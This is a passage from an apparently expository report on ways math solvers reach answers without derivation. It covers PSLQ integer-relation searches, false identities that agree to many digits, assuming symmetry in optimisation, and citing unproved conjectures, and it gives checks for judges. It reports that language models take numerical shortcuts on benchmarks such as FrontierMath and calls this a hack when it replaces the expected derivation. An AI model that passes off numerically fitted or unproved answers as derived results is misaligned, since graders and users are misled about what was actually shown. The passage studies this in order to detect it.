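Suppose there are six numbers between 0 and 1, and coefficients of up to three digits, so the rule requires at least 18 digits. There are 1999⁶, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁹, choices of coefficients, but half as many different relations, because reversing every sign gives the same relation. The totals are typically about 800 in size, and around one in 10¹⁸ lies within 10⁻¹⁵ of zero. A solver who accepts a match to 15 decimal places should therefore expect about 30 accidental relations. Rounding the inputs to 15 places increases that number, because the solver then has to accept larger totals. At 50 places, the chance of even one accidental relation is about one in 3 × 10³³.

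In practice, PSLQ needs slightly more digits than the rule suggests, about 15% more for most problems according to Bailey and Broadhurst. This estimate fits Broadhurst's search for a polynomial of degree 120 connected with the logistic map, a simple equation that produces chaotic behaviour. The list had 121 numbers and the largest coefficient, 257³⁰, has 73 digits, so the rule gives 8,833 digits. He used 10,000 and found the polynomial, which other mathematicians later proved correct. *The PSLQ Algorithm for Empirical Data* (2017) gives an example with 50 numbers and nine-digit coefficients, where the rule's 450 digits were not enough and the search worked reliably only beyond 487.

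The rule also gives the largest coefficient that a search can detect, about 10^(D/n). *High-Precision Computation and PSLQ Identification of Stokes Multipliers for Anharmonic Oscillators* (2026) calculates a limit of one million from 30 digits and five constants. But the target also counts as an entry in the search, so n is six and the limit is 100,000.

### A formula for π that the search found first

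Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe (1997), in *On the Rapid Computation of Various Polylogarithmic Constants*, published this formula, in which k runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on:

π = Σ (1/16ᵏ) × [4/(8k + 1) − 2/(8k + 4) − 1/(8k + 5) − 1/(8k + 6)]

A computer can use the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe formula to find the billionth digit of π in base 16 without computing the earlier ones. If Sⱼ is the sum of 1/(16ᵏ(8k + j)) over all k ≥ 0, the formula is the integer relation π − 4S₁ + 2S₄ + S₅ + S₆ = 0. Bailey and colleagues found it by guessing and by searching extensively with PSLQ.

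The proof takes a few lines of calculus. Since 1/(1 − x⁸) = 1 + x⁸ + x¹⁶ + …, multiplying by xʲ⁻¹ and integrating from 0 to 1/√2 gives Sⱼ divided by the jth power of √2. This turns the whole formula into a single integral. After the substitution y = √2·x, the integral runs from 0 to 1 and the integrand is

(16y − 16)/((y² − 2)(y² − 2y + 2)) = 4y/(y² − 2) − (4y − 8)/(y² − 2y + 2).

The first fraction contributes −2 ln 2 and the second contributes 2 ln 2 + π, so the total is π. Bailey and colleagues remark that the proof "entirely conceals the route to discovery." A solution that includes this proof has derived the formula, even though the solver first learned it from decimals.

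These sums also satisfy a second relation, −8S₁ + 8S₂ + 4S₃ + 8S₄ + 2S₅ + 2S₆ − S₇ = 0, which does not involve π. An algorithm that looks for a relation among π and all of these sums may return this one instead. Adding a multiple of it to the first relation gives other correct formulas for π, so a search can return a correct formula that differs from the published one.

Finding a proof can be much harder. Bailey and Borwein used 1,024 processors to compute another Ising integral, E₅, to 250 digits, and PSLQ matched it to a combination of eleven constants. Written without fractions, the relation between these twelve numbers has coefficients of up to five digits, so finding it takes about 60 digits. Bailey and Borwein estimate that the agreement is at least 180 orders of magnitude beyond chance. They are confident in the formula but mark it with a question mark because they have no proof.

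### Numbers that agree for a long time and then differ

The count of accidental relations assumes that the totals behave like random numbers. But two unequal quantities with a hidden connection can agree to far more digits than chance would explain. *Strange Series and High Precision Fraud* (Borwein and Borwein, 1992) lists twelve formulas, seven of which are false even though each of the seven is correct to at least 30 digits.

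One of the seven adds ⌊n tanh π⌋/10ⁿ over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The sum agrees with 1/81 to 267 digits. *Close but no cigar* (2021) traces the agreement to tanh π being about 0.99627, just below 1. Rounding n tanh π down therefore gives n − 1 at first, and a series with n − 1 in every numerator adds up to exactly 1/81. But n tanh π falls short of n by about 0.0037n. This gap first exceeds 1 at n = 269, where the small-case pattern fails. The numerator there is n − 2, and the sum falls below 1/81 by about 10⁻²⁶⁹.

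Another false formula sets √π equal to the sum of e^(−n²/10¹⁰) over all integers n, divided by 10⁵. The two sides agree to more than 42 billion digits. Bradshaw and Vignat (2023), in *Dubious Identities*, explain that the terms are the heights of the bell curve e^(−x²) at points 10⁻⁵ apart. Dividing their sum by 10⁵ therefore approximates the area under the curve with rectangles of width 10⁻⁵, and that area is exactly √π. The error is easy to see with rectangles of width 1, since the sum is then 1.77264 and √π is 1.77245.

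A cosine integral gives a similar surprise. Multiply cos(2x) by cos(x), cos(x/2), cos(x/3) and so on without end, and integrate the product from 0 to infinity. Baez (2023), in *A Curious Integral*, gives the value next to π/8:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Integral | 0.3926990816987241548078304229099378605246454… |
| π/8 | 0.3926990816987241548078304229099378605246461… |

The cosine integral and π/8 agree to 41 decimal places and differ by about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴³. The cause is the same as for the Borwein integrals. The cosine integral equals π/8 times the probability that the same random sum, now with infinitely many terms, lies between −2 and 2. Because 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … grows without limit, the random sum can fall outside this range, but only if nearly all of a long run of early terms are close to their limits on the same side. The probability of this is about 2 × 10⁻⁴².

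A solver who computed this integral, I, to 40 digits would get the false relation 8I − π = 0. The rule requires only two digits for two numbers with one-digit coefficients, so the relation would pass with 38 digits to spare, with a drop of far more than 20 orders of magnitude and a return on investment of about 19.

### When decimals prove the answer

Decimals can prove an exact value if a theorem limits the possible values, just as a bound on a polynomial's degree can turn a fit into a proof. For example, the probability of any event in six rolls of a fair die is a whole number divided by 6⁶ = 46,656. If a solver computes the probability with a proven error below 1/93,312, only one fraction is possible.

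The same reasoning applies to a root of a polynomial if the solver can bound the polynomial's degree and the size of its coefficients in advance. A combination of the root's powers is then either exactly zero or at least a certain distance from zero. *The PSLQ Algorithm for Empirical Data* calls this distance a gap bound. The paper treats it as strong evidence for a relation if PSLQ keeps returning that relation at ever higher precision. However, there is no known way to confirm the relation in finitely many steps without a gap bound, and mathematicians have no such bound for most combinations of constants like π² and ζ(3).

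The decimals also need a proven error bound. Ordinary numerical integration only estimates its error, while ball arithmetic stores each number as a midpoint and a radius and carries a guaranteed bound through every operation.

### How language models use these methods

A language model with a Python tool can do this search in a few lines of code. It evaluates the integral or series with mpmath, a library for high-precision arithmetic, and picks candidate constants suited to the problem, such as π², ln 2 and ζ(3). It then runs the library's PSLQ function and submits the resulting formula. A correct formula would earn full marks on FrontierMath, where Jay Pantone saw models take numerical shortcuts on his problems. Problem writers can block the search by choosing answers with no recognisable form.

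Inverse symbolic lookup doesn't require choosing candidates first. Bailey's *High-Precision Arithmetic and Mathematical Physics* lists the Inverse Symbolic Calculator, an online service that takes a decimal and looks for an expression with that value. A model without tools can do something similar from memory, such as recognising 0.915965… as Catalan's constant, 1 − 1/3² + 1/5² − …. Lookup can produce accidental matches because it compares the decimal with so many expressions. If a table held a billion formulas with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, an eight-digit decimal would match about ten of them by chance.

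In some systems, PSLQ corrects a language model's errors. *From Euler to AI* (2025) reports using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to extract formulas for π from papers. The model sometimes got a formula's value wrong by leaving out a multiplier or a simple step of arithmetic. In one case, the right value was (256 + 75π)/(256 − 75π). PSLQ can find the exact form of such a value v because multiplying out the fraction gives a whole-number relation among 1, π, v and vπ. The relation is more credible because the formula was already believed to involve π, but that belief doesn't prove it.

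*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) describes a more demanding procedure. Claude, Anthropic's model, operates a set of programs that look for closed forms of Feynman integrals, which physicists use to calculate how particles interact. The programs compute every digit. Schwartz accepts a relation only if its coefficients are far smaller than the largest that the precision could detect, it stays the same at two precisions, and the search also recovers a known relation planted as a control. The resulting formula must then match an independent calculation to at least 30 digits at points not used to find it. Of the thirty integrals completed this way, fifteen already had published closed forms, and the new results agreed with all of them. Schwartz states that the evidence is numerical and is not a symbolic proof.

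Benchmarks that accept formulas on numerical evidence have the same limitation. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a benchmark that includes problems asking for unknown closed forms. To discourage fitting, the prompt shows at most five significant figures of the target. An answer passes if it uses only permitted operations and matches a reference value to 20 digits, or to fewer if fewer are known. Wang and colleagues call such answers high-confidence conjectures until someone proves them. A 20-digit comparison would accept π/8 as the value of the cosine integral.

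*The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (Ramanujan Machine Group, 2026) instead gives solvers formulas for constants such as π and e and asks for proofs. Anyone can check the formulas numerically to any precision. According to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), widely used language models could not solve any of the ten problems from a single prompt when the challenge opened in July 2026. Many people who submitted solutions over the next two months solved some.

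### Checks on a closed form found from decimals

A judge can start by comparing the number of correct digits with n × d, counting the target as one of the n numbers. If the solver tried several lists of constants, each list adds to the expected number of accidental relations. The search for a closed form of λ∞ ran 250 tests in one stage alone. If a write-up shows only the successful list, readers can't tell how much searching came before it.

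Recomputing at double the precision exposes most coincidences. A true relation keeps its coefficients and its total moves closer to zero, while an accidental one is usually replaced by a relation with different, larger coefficients. Computing the cosine integral to 80 digits would show that 8I − π is about 6 × 10⁻⁴² in size rather than zero, but even 200 digits would not expose the false formula for 1/81. The new calculation should use a different method if possible, because a program can print 50 digits of an integral when only the first 12 are correct.

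Another test is to add constants to the list. If the relation is real, the algorithm should return it again with zeros for the new constants, provided the precision rises with the length of the list. The new constants must not be combinations of the old ones. With both ln 2 and ln 4 on the list, the algorithm may return 2 ln 2 − ln 4 = 0, which is true but doesn't involve the target.

If the problem contains a parameter, changing it can reveal an error that computing more digits would miss. The bell-curve formula is accurate to billions of digits at width 10⁻⁵ but wrong in the fourth decimal place at width 1. Schwartz's comparison at new points uses the same idea.

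The judge should also ask why those constants should appear. In Schwartz's method, the singularities and geometry of an integral determine, before any fitting, which functions can occur. In the formula for π, the sums Sⱼ come from integrals of powers of x divided by 1 − x⁸, and this connection leads directly to the proof. Ren and colleagues accept numerical computation that verifies a result the solver has already derived, but count it as a hack when it replaces the expected derivation. If the solver gives no reason for the constants beyond the numerical match, the closed form is still a conjecture.

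## Assuming symmetry or a typical case in optimisation problems

Many problems require the solver to find the largest or smallest value that an expression or arrangement can reach. A derivation must compare one candidate with every other possibility, which is usually the hard part. A solver can skip that comparison by guessing where the optimum lies. If the variables are interchangeable, the usual guess is that they are all equal, which leaves only one value to compute.

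The AoPS Wiki, a competition mathematics website, presents this guess as a contest technique in its article *Principle of Insufficient Reason*. The article's proof section reads only "There is not a proof". One exercise asks for the largest area of a hexagon inscribed in a circle of radius 1. Assuming the hexagon is regular gives the right answer, 3√3/2 (about 2.598).

In *An example of a symmetric function with an asymmetric minimum*, Evan Chen, writing as vEnhance (2026), asks for the smallest value of (ab − 1)² + (a − 3)² + (b − 3)² for real numbers a and b. If we assume a = b, the smallest value is about 6.0198, when both equal the cube root of 3. But a = 1 and b = 2 give exactly 6. Chen often sees the mistake of assuming symmetry in applications to his olympiad training programme, and also from language models.

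Multiplying out and regrouping shows that the expression equals (ab − 2)² + (a + b − 3)² + 6, so it is never below 6, and it reaches 6 only when ab = 2 and a + b = 3. Two equal numbers that add up to 3 have product 2.25, so they can't meet both conditions.

### The Purkiss principle

Symmetry can still guarantee a critical point, which is weaker than an optimum. Suppose a smooth function f and a smooth constraint are both symmetric in the variables. At a point where all the variables are equal, the partial derivatives of f are equal, and so are those of the constraint. Unless the constraint's derivatives are zero there, a small movement along the constraint leaves f unchanged to first order, so the point is a critical point. In more general settings, a configuration that is critical among symmetric ones need not be critical among all of them. *The principle of symmetric criticality* (Palais,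 1979) gives counterexamples, but proves that it is critical among all of them when the symmetries preserve distance, as swapping variables does.

A critical point can be a minimum, a maximum or neither. In the nineteenth century, Terquem and Purkiss independently noticed that the symmetric point is often a minimum or maximum, and Bunyakovskij found an exception. Waterhouse named the observation the Purkiss principle in *Do symmetric problems have symmetric solutions?* (1983). He proved that, under a symmetric constraint, a symmetric function with continuous second derivatives has a local maximum or minimum at the symmetric point, except in degenerate cases. To first order, the constraint allows only movements whose components add up to zero. Symmetry forces the function to curve equally in all those directions, so it curves upwards in all of them, downwards in all of them or, in the degenerate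 case, not at all.

Chen's function has no constraint, so this theorem doesn't apply. His symmetric point is a minimum along the line a = b and a local maximum in the perpendicular direction.

Even when the theorem applies, the extremum may be of the wrong kind, or only local. For nonnegative a, b and c with sum 3, these expressions all equal 3 at the symmetric point:

| Expression | Smallest value | Largest value |
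|---|---|---|
| ab + bc + ca | 0 at (3, 0, 0) | 3 at (1, 1, 1) |
| a² + b² + c² | 3 at (1, 1, 1) | 9 at (3, 0, 0) |
| a²b² + b²c² + c²a² | 0 at (3, 0, 0) | 5.0625 at (1.5, 1.5, 0) |

The expression in the last row is degenerate at (1, 1, 1). If a = b = t and c = 3 − 2t, it becomes 9t⁴ − 24t³ + 18t², with derivative 36t(t − 1)². The derivative is zero at t = 1 but positive on both sides, so the value rises through 3 and reaches 5.0625 at t = 1.5, where c = 0. The symmetric point is neither a maximum nor a minimum, since (1.1, 1.1, 0.8) gives 3.0129 and (0.9, 0.9, 1.2) gives 2.9889. A solver who only looks for a zero derivative will find t = 1 and may report 3 as the maximum.

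Brilliant's *Inequalities with Strange Equality Conditions* has a similar example. With the same constraint, x²y + y²z + z²x is 3 when the variables are equal, but 4 at (0, 2, 1).

### Convexity and smoothing

A function is convex if its value at an average of several points is never greater than the average of its values at those points. Borwein and Zhu (2013), in *Variational methods in the presence of symmetry*, use this property to justify setting the variables equal. Suppose a convex function has a minimum, and reordering its variables does not change its value. Then every reordering of the minimum point also gives the minimum. The average of all these reorderings has equal coordinates, and by convexity the function's value there is no greater, so this point also gives the minimum, provided the problem allows such averages.

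For a maximum, the function has to be concave, which reverses the inequality. The reversed inequality proves the answer to the inscribed hexagon problem. If the hexagon contains the circle's centre, its area is half the sum of the sines of its six central angles. Sine is concave between 0° and 180°, so equal angles give the largest sum. A hexagon that doesn't contain the centre fits inside half the disc, whose area of about 1.571 is smaller than the regular hexagon's.

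Smoothing is a more flexible method. Kedlaya's olympiad notes *A < B* (1999) use it to prove that positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are all equal. If the numbers are not all equal, one is below the average m and another is above it. Replacing one of these two by m, and the other by whatever keeps the sum the same, raises their product. Each replacement makes at least one more number equal to m, so the process ends after finitely many steps. If the solver instead replaced each pair by its own average, the process might never end, and the proof would need a further argument about the limit.

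A smoothing proof must show that every move improves the value. Moving a and b closer together while keeping their sum fixed raises ab. In the worked inequality, the same move raises a²b² + b²c² + c²a² if ab is already greater than c², but lowers it if ab stays below c². A solution that claims the symmetric maximum "by smoothing" has missed this condition.

A different move proves the correct maximum. Let c be the smallest of the three numbers. The move adds c/2 to each of the other two and sets c to 0. The new value is (a + c/2)²(b + c/2)², which equals a²b² + abc(a + b) plus nonnegative terms. Since c is no larger than a or b, abc(a + b) is at least c²(a² + b²), so the move never lowers the value. The two remaining numbers add up to 3, so their product is at most 2.25 and the value is at most 2.25² = 5.0625.

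Some theorems restrict local extrema to the symmetric point without assuming convexity. *A Note on Extrema of Linear Combinations of Elementary Symmetric Functions* (2011) concerns the sums of all products of k different variables, such as ab + bc + ca for k = 2. If the variables are real with a fixed sum, a linear combination of these sums of degree at least two can have a local extremum only where all the variables are equal. The worked expression contains squares and isn't such a combination. Even when the theorem applies, the local extremum may not be global. For example, if a + b + c = 3, abc has a local maximum of 1 at (1, 1, 1) but equals 325 at (−5, −5, 13).

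### The largest hexagon of diameter 1

The regular hexagon is no longer the largest if the hexagon problem requires that no two corners be more than 1 apart, instead of requiring the corners to lie on a circle. Under this condition, the regular hexagon has area 3√3/8, about 0.6495. The largest hexagon, which Ron Graham found in the 1970s, has area 0.674981, about 3.9% more, and its only symmetry is a reflection. *Big little hexagon* (Cook, 2026) lists its corners, which are approximately (0, 0), (0.402, ±0.5), (0.939, ±0.344) and (1, 0).

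Checking small cases would also have misled a solver here. According to MathWorld's *Biggest Little Polygon*, the regular polygon is best for every odd number of sides, and the square ties for best with infinitely many other quadrilaterals. A solver who checked the triangle, square and pentagon would find the regular shape optimal each time.

A regular pentagon of diameter 1 has area 0.657, already more than the regular hexagon, so the regular hexagon is not optimal. Adding a sixth corner directly outward from the middle of one side of the pentagon, at distance 1 from the opposite corner, gives a hexagon with area 0.672. Finding Graham's optimum is much harder. MathWorld gives its exact area as a root of a polynomial of degree 10.

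### Assuming a typical configuration

A solver may instead assume that the best arrangement is generic, with no coincidences such as three lines through one point or a variable at the edge of its range. This can contradict the assumption of symmetry. In the circle problem, six points give 31 regions, but if they are evenly spaced, three lines meet at the centre and there are only 30.

The generic assumption is sound when the question asks for the largest number of regions. Moving one point slightly can split a triple crossing into ordinary crossings, which adds a region, so an arrangement with a triple crossing can't be best. If the question asks for the smallest number, then by the same argument, a generic arrangement is not best.

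Another AoPS Wiki exercise is to find the range of (ab + bc + ca)/(a + b + c)² when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle. The symmetric case, an equilateral triangle, gives the maximum, 1/3. The lower limit is 1/4, which the ratio approaches only in the degenerate case where one side shrinks to zero.

Solvers also make the opposite mistake and treat a special arrangement as typical. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) includes a model's solution to the tiling problem from the 2025 IMO, where the goal is to find the fewest tiles that leave one uncovered cell in every row and column. The model assumed "without loss of generality" that all the uncovered cells lay on the diagonal, arguing that relabelling the columns to put them there could not change the number of tiles.

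Relabelling preserves the condition on rows and columns, but it can separate neighbouring columns and so split a tile. In the 4 × 4 arrangement with five tiles, the central tile covers columns 2 and 3. The relabelling turns them into columns 1 and 4, and the diagonal arrangement needs six tiles.

### Why symmetric guesses often succeed

Contest problems favour the guess because many of them rest on classical inequalities that become equalities when the variables are equal. IneqMath, the inequality benchmark that Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, includes a training problem that amounts to finding the smallest value of

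√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²).

The reference solution uses Minkowski's inequality, a form of the triangle inequality. A solver who sets a = b = c only has to minimise a function of one variable. Its minimum, at a = 1/2, is the right answer, 3√2/2, so final-answer grading would accept it.

There may also be a geometric reason. Schneider (2026), in *Metric Rarity and the Emergence of Symmetry in G-Invariant Potential Surfaces*, describes symmetric functions using quantities such as s = a + b and p = ab. Real numbers a and b with given s and p exist only if s² ≥ 4p, and they are equal when s² = 4p. Chen's function is lowest at s = 3 and p = 2, where s² = 9 and 4p = 8, so a and b are real and different. The function (p − 3)² + (s − 3)² would be lowest at s = p = 3, but no real a and b give those values, because s² < 4p there. Its minimum over real pairs is on the boundary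 s² = 4p, where a = b.

Schneider proves that the allowed region's share of the whole space shrinks faster than exponentially as the number of variables grows, and proposes that this is why minima tend to lie on the region's edge, where some of the variables are equal. An experiment on 1,000 random symmetric polynomials in five variables supports this hypothesis. At the lowest minimum found for each polynomial, the variables took about 1.48 different values on average, compared with 2.88 for critical points in the middle of the range. An average of 1.48 implies that guessing the fully symmetric point, where all five variables are equal, would have been right for more than half of the polynomials and wrong for at least 12%.

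Clusters of atoms show why a typical configuration is a poor guide to the best one. For 13 atoms in a standard model of their attraction and repulsion, Schneider reports that about 94% of the 30,517 known critical arrangements have no symmetry, but the one with the lowest energy is a regular icosahedron, which is highly symmetric. For clusters of up to 150 atoms, about 83% of the lowest-energy arrangements have some symmetry, so a solver can't assume that the best arrangement is symmetric either.

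### Checks on a claimed optimum

A judge should ask for an example that reaches the claimed value and a proof that nothing does better. *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, requires both for full marks on the 2025 tiling problem. *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026) describes a multi-agent AI system that produced both. Its verifier rejected an unsupported claim that a tiling with 2112 tiles existed and required an explicit construction. The resulting tiling has 44² central tiles and 4 × 44 along the edges, and a program confirmed that they cover all 4,098,600 required cells. The system had also tried to prove that at least 2700 tiles were needed, but the explicit tiling disproved this. A separate argument proved that 2112 was the minimum.

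For a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, checking the critical points and the boundary can be enough. The university course material on Ximera explains that the extreme value theorem guarantees a maximum and a minimum in this case, so the solver only has to compare the candidates. If the region is unbounded or leaves out its boundary, the solver also has to prove that an optimum exists.

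For symmetric polynomials in three nonnegative variables, Brilliant's *the uvw method* often reduces the candidates to points where two variables are equal or one is zero. A quicker test, for any number of nonnegative variables with a fixed sum, is to divide the sum equally among k of them and set the rest to zero. In the worked inequality, k = 1, 2 and 3 give 0, 5.0625 and 3, so the symmetric point (k = 3) is not the maximum.

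A numerical search should start from many random points with unequal variables. Gradient descent moves equal variables by equal amounts, so a search that starts with a = b in Chen's problem keeps them equal and stops at 6.0198. With small enough steps, any start with a ≠ b leads to 6. Finding a better value refutes the claimed optimum, but failing to find one is only evidence for it.

For arrangements, the judge can test the proposed pattern on small cases. The 4 × 4 grid is enough to refute the diagonal tiling.

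## Relying on unproved conjectures and probabilistic models

A solver can also reach a number by relying on a general statement that nobody has proved. The solver may cite a conjecture as if it were a theorem, and that citation may be the only gap in the argument. Or the solver may treat fixed objects, such as the prime numbers, as random and compute an expected value. Mathematicians openly do both when they look for conjectures, and the constants they get are often right. When a constant is wrong, the usual reason is that two events that looked independent were connected.

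### Cramér's model and twin primes

Near a large number n, about one in every ln n integers is prime. In the 1930s, the mathematician Harald Cramér turned this theorem into a model in which each integer n from 3 upwards is "prime" with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. In this model, the expected number of primes up to x is close to the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x. For x = 10⁸, the integral is about 5,762,208, and the actual number of primes is 5,761,455.

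The model does much worse with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If n and n + 2 were independently prime, both would be prime with probability close to 1/(ln n)². Adding these probabilities up to 10⁸ gives about 333,530 pairs. The true number is 440,312, so the model's estimate is almost a quarter too low.

The error comes from ignoring divisibility. The same calculation gives about 333,530 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive integers is even.

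G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had already published a formula in 1923 that corrects for each prime p separately. The probability that neither of two independent random integers is a multiple of p is (1 − 1/p)². For a random integer n and n + 2, the probability is 1/2 when p = 2, because both are odd or both are even. When p is odd, it is 1 − 2/p, because n has to avoid two of the p possible remainders. The correction factor for p is the probability for n and n + 2 divided by the probability for independent integers.

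| p | True share | Share if independent | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 3/5 | 16/25 | 15/16 |
| 7 | 5/7 | 36/49 | 35/36 |

The product of the corrections for all primes is about 1.32032. Multiplying 333,530 by this number gives 440,368, only 56 more than the true count.

The Hardy–Littlewood formula is still a conjecture. It assumes that primes behave independently once the solver has allowed for divisibility by each prime p. The formula would imply that there are infinitely many twin primes. That much weaker statement was still unproved in September 2026, when *A human set a new mathematical record* (Mackenzie, 2026) reported human and OpenAI results towards it.

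### Limits and exact counts

A problem might ask for the limit of the number of twin primes up to x divided by the integral of 1/(ln t)². The heuristic gives 1.32032…, and final-answer grading would accept it. If the problem instead asked for the number of twin primes below 10⁸, the heuristic would give 440,368, which is wrong.

Exact finite answers are riskier than limits because any error changes an exact count, while a limit ignores errors that grow more slowly than the main term. In a random model, a count near 440,000 typically varies by about its square root, or 660, so the solver can't rely on the last three digits. An error of 56 is smaller than this typical variation.

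Proving the conjecture would not remove this risk. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from the logarithmic integral li(x) by less than √x ln x/(8π) for all x ≥ 2657. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make this bound unconditional, but at x = 10⁸ the bound only places the count within about 7,329 of li(x). To get the exact count, the solver would still have to run a program that finds or counts the primes.

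### Maier's theorem

Cramér's model also fails for short intervals, even when they are long enough for random variation to become negligible. For any fixed λ above 2, it implies that the integers from x to x + (ln x)^λ include about (ln x)^(λ−1) primes, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as x grows. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that, for every such λ, infinitely many of these intervals have too many primes by some fixed percentage, and infinitely many have too few.

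Maier multiplied all the primes up to a number z to get P, then arranged integers in a table. Each row starts just after a multiple of P and lists y consecutive integers, so the numbers in each column all leave the same remainder when divided by P. If that remainder shares a factor with P, the column has no primes. The primes are spread almost evenly over the other columns.

The average number of primes in a row therefore depends on how many integers from 1 to y have no prime factor up to z. Treating divisibility by different primes as independent gives the estimate y(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5)…, with one factor for each prime up to z. But if y = z³, the true count is about 1.005 times this estimate, however large z is. An average row then has about 0.5% more primes than Cramér's model predicts, so at least one row has that many. Maier chose z in proportion to ln x, which makes y comparable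 to (ln x)³.

A solver who uses a probabilistic model to find a constant may get the wrong one. Cramér's model suggests that the largest gaps between primes near x are about (ln x)². Andrew Granville adjusted the model for small prime factors, and his version suggests that the largest gaps are at least 1.12 times as large. A solver who knows only one of these models would not know that another reasonable model gives a different constant.

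### Random models of class groups

A number field is a finite extension of the rational numbers. Each number field has a finite class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails in the field, and the size of this group is the class number. A solver who treated class numbers as random integers would expect one in three to be divisible by 3.

In 1983, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra proposed a better model for the class groups of fields obtained by adding the square root of a negative integer to the rationals. They assigned each group a probability inversely proportional to its number of symmetries. Under this model, the share of class numbers divisible by 3 is 1 − (1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/27)…, or about 44%. The model agrees with Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn's theorem that these class groups have, on average, two elements whose cube is the identity.

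Cohen and Lenstra left the factors of 2 in the class group's order out of their random model because the primes dividing the field's discriminant force many of them to appear. Treating the whole class group as random would ignore this constraint, just as Cramér's model of the primes omits the effect of divisibility by small primes on how often twin primes occur.

### Artin's conjecture and the missing factor

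An integer g is a primitive root modulo a prime p if its powers leave every nonzero remainder on division by p. For example, 2 is a primitive root modulo 5, because its powers leave 2, 4, 3 and 1. It is not a primitive root modulo 7, because its powers leave only 2, 4 and 1. *A non-abelian large sieve and Artin's primitive root conjecture* (2026) recounts that Gauss asked how often 10 is a primitive root but did not conjecture an answer. In 1927, Emil Artin conjectured that every integer other than −1 and the perfect squares is a primitive root for infinitely many primes. He also predicted the share of primes for which this happens.

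The prediction comes from listing the ways g can fail. It fails at a prime q if q divides p − 1 and g is a qth power modulo p. If it fails at no q, it is a primitive root. About one prime p in q − 1 satisfies the first condition, and for those primes g is a qth power about one time in q. The probability of failure at q is therefore 1/(q(q − 1)). If failures at different q are independent, the share of primes for which g is a primitive root is

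(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/6)(1 − 1/20)(1 − 1/42)… ≈ 0.37396.

Each of these probabilities is right for g = 5, but the failures at q = 2 and q = 5 are not independent. By the law of quadratic reciprocity, 5 is a square modulo p, and so fails at q = 2, when p leaves remainder 1 or 4 on division by 5. A prime p can fail at q = 5 only if it leaves remainder 1. Every prime that fails at 5 therefore also fails at 2, and the factor 1 − 1/20 = 19/20 should not be in the product. Removing it multiplies the density by 20/19, which gives about 0.39364.

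Computations by Derrick and Emma Lehmer in the 1950s revealed the discrepancy, and Artin then worked out the correction. A small computation would not have been enough, because the two densities predict about 63 and 66 successes among the 168 primes below 1000, a difference smaller than ordinary random variation. Among the 78,498 primes below one million, they predict about 29,355 and 30,900, a difference much larger than the random variation of around 140.

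Testing other small bases would have made the wrong rule look right, because it needs no correction for 2, 3, 6, 7 and 10. A solver who checked the formula for 2 and 10 and then used it for 5 would get the wrong answer. This risk is relevant to benchmarks because one of the public FrontierMath sample problems requires six decimals of a related density, which compares the powers of 2 and 3 modulo p.

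### Hooley's conditional proof

A conditional result is a statement proved by assuming that a named conjecture is true. For example, in 1967 Christopher Hooley proved Artin's conjecture on primitive roots by assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH) for Dedekind zeta functions (Johnston and Naik, 2026, *The least prime with a given primitive root*). His proof also gives the corrected densities.

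The Riemann zeta function is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s. The Riemann hypothesis states that all its zeros, except those at the negative even integers, have real part 1/2. Each number field has its own version, the Dedekind zeta function, and the generalized Riemann hypothesis (GRH) is the corresponding statement for these functions. The closer the zeros' real parts are to 1/2, the more accurately one can count primes with a given behaviour in that field.

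Hooley used the field Kq, formed by adding all the qth roots of 1 and of g to the rational numbers. With finitely many exceptions, p fails at q exactly when the polynomials that define Kq factor completely modulo p. Counting the primes up to x that fail at q is thus a question about primes in Kq, and GRH gives an error of around √x, up to logarithmic factors. Hooley divided the values of q into four ranges.

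| Range of q | How Hooley handled the failures | Needs GRH |
|---|---|---|
| Up to (ln x)/6 | Counted them by inclusion and exclusion, which gives the density | Yes |
| Up to √x/(ln x)² | Added the estimates for each q and found a negligible total | Yes |
| Up to √x ln x | Counted every p for which q divides p − 1; the range is short enough to make the total negligible | No |
| Above √x ln x | Noted that p divides gᵐ − 1 for some m below √x/ln x, and that these numbers have few prime factors | No |

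Inclusion-exclusion uses the combined fields for several values of q. For g = 5, the field K₅ contains the square root of 5, so the calculation automatically includes the 20/19 correction.

Without assuming GRH, mathematicians had proved weaker results. *A non-abelian large sieve and Artin's primitive root conjecture* cites Rajiv Gupta and Ram Murty's proof that at least one number in a particular set of 13 satisfies the conjecture. Roger Heath-Brown later proved that at least one of 2, 3 and 5 does, but his argument doesn't identify which.

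### Disclosed conditions and hidden assumptions

A solution that contains the line "assuming GRH for the fields Kq, the density for base 5 is 0.39364" is ordinary mathematics if it cites Hooley correctly. It proves an implication, and the reader can judge the assumption. A solution that contains only "by Hooley's theorem, the density is 0.39364" cites a real theorem but omits its hypothesis, so the reader believes it proves more than it does. In 1993, Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn asked for speculative mathematics in general to be labeled as clearly as the assumption in the first solution.

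A paper can label exactly which of its results depend on an unproved conjecture. *Discrete Fourier Transform Approach to Cyclically Covering Subspaces* (2026) states one lower bound "under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" because its proof uses the density of primes for which 2 is a primitive root. The next bound, which concerns 3 instead of 2, doesn't need the hypothesis. Its proof uses only the primes for which the powers of 3, modulo the prime, repeat after an odd number of steps, and these are known to make up a third of all primes.

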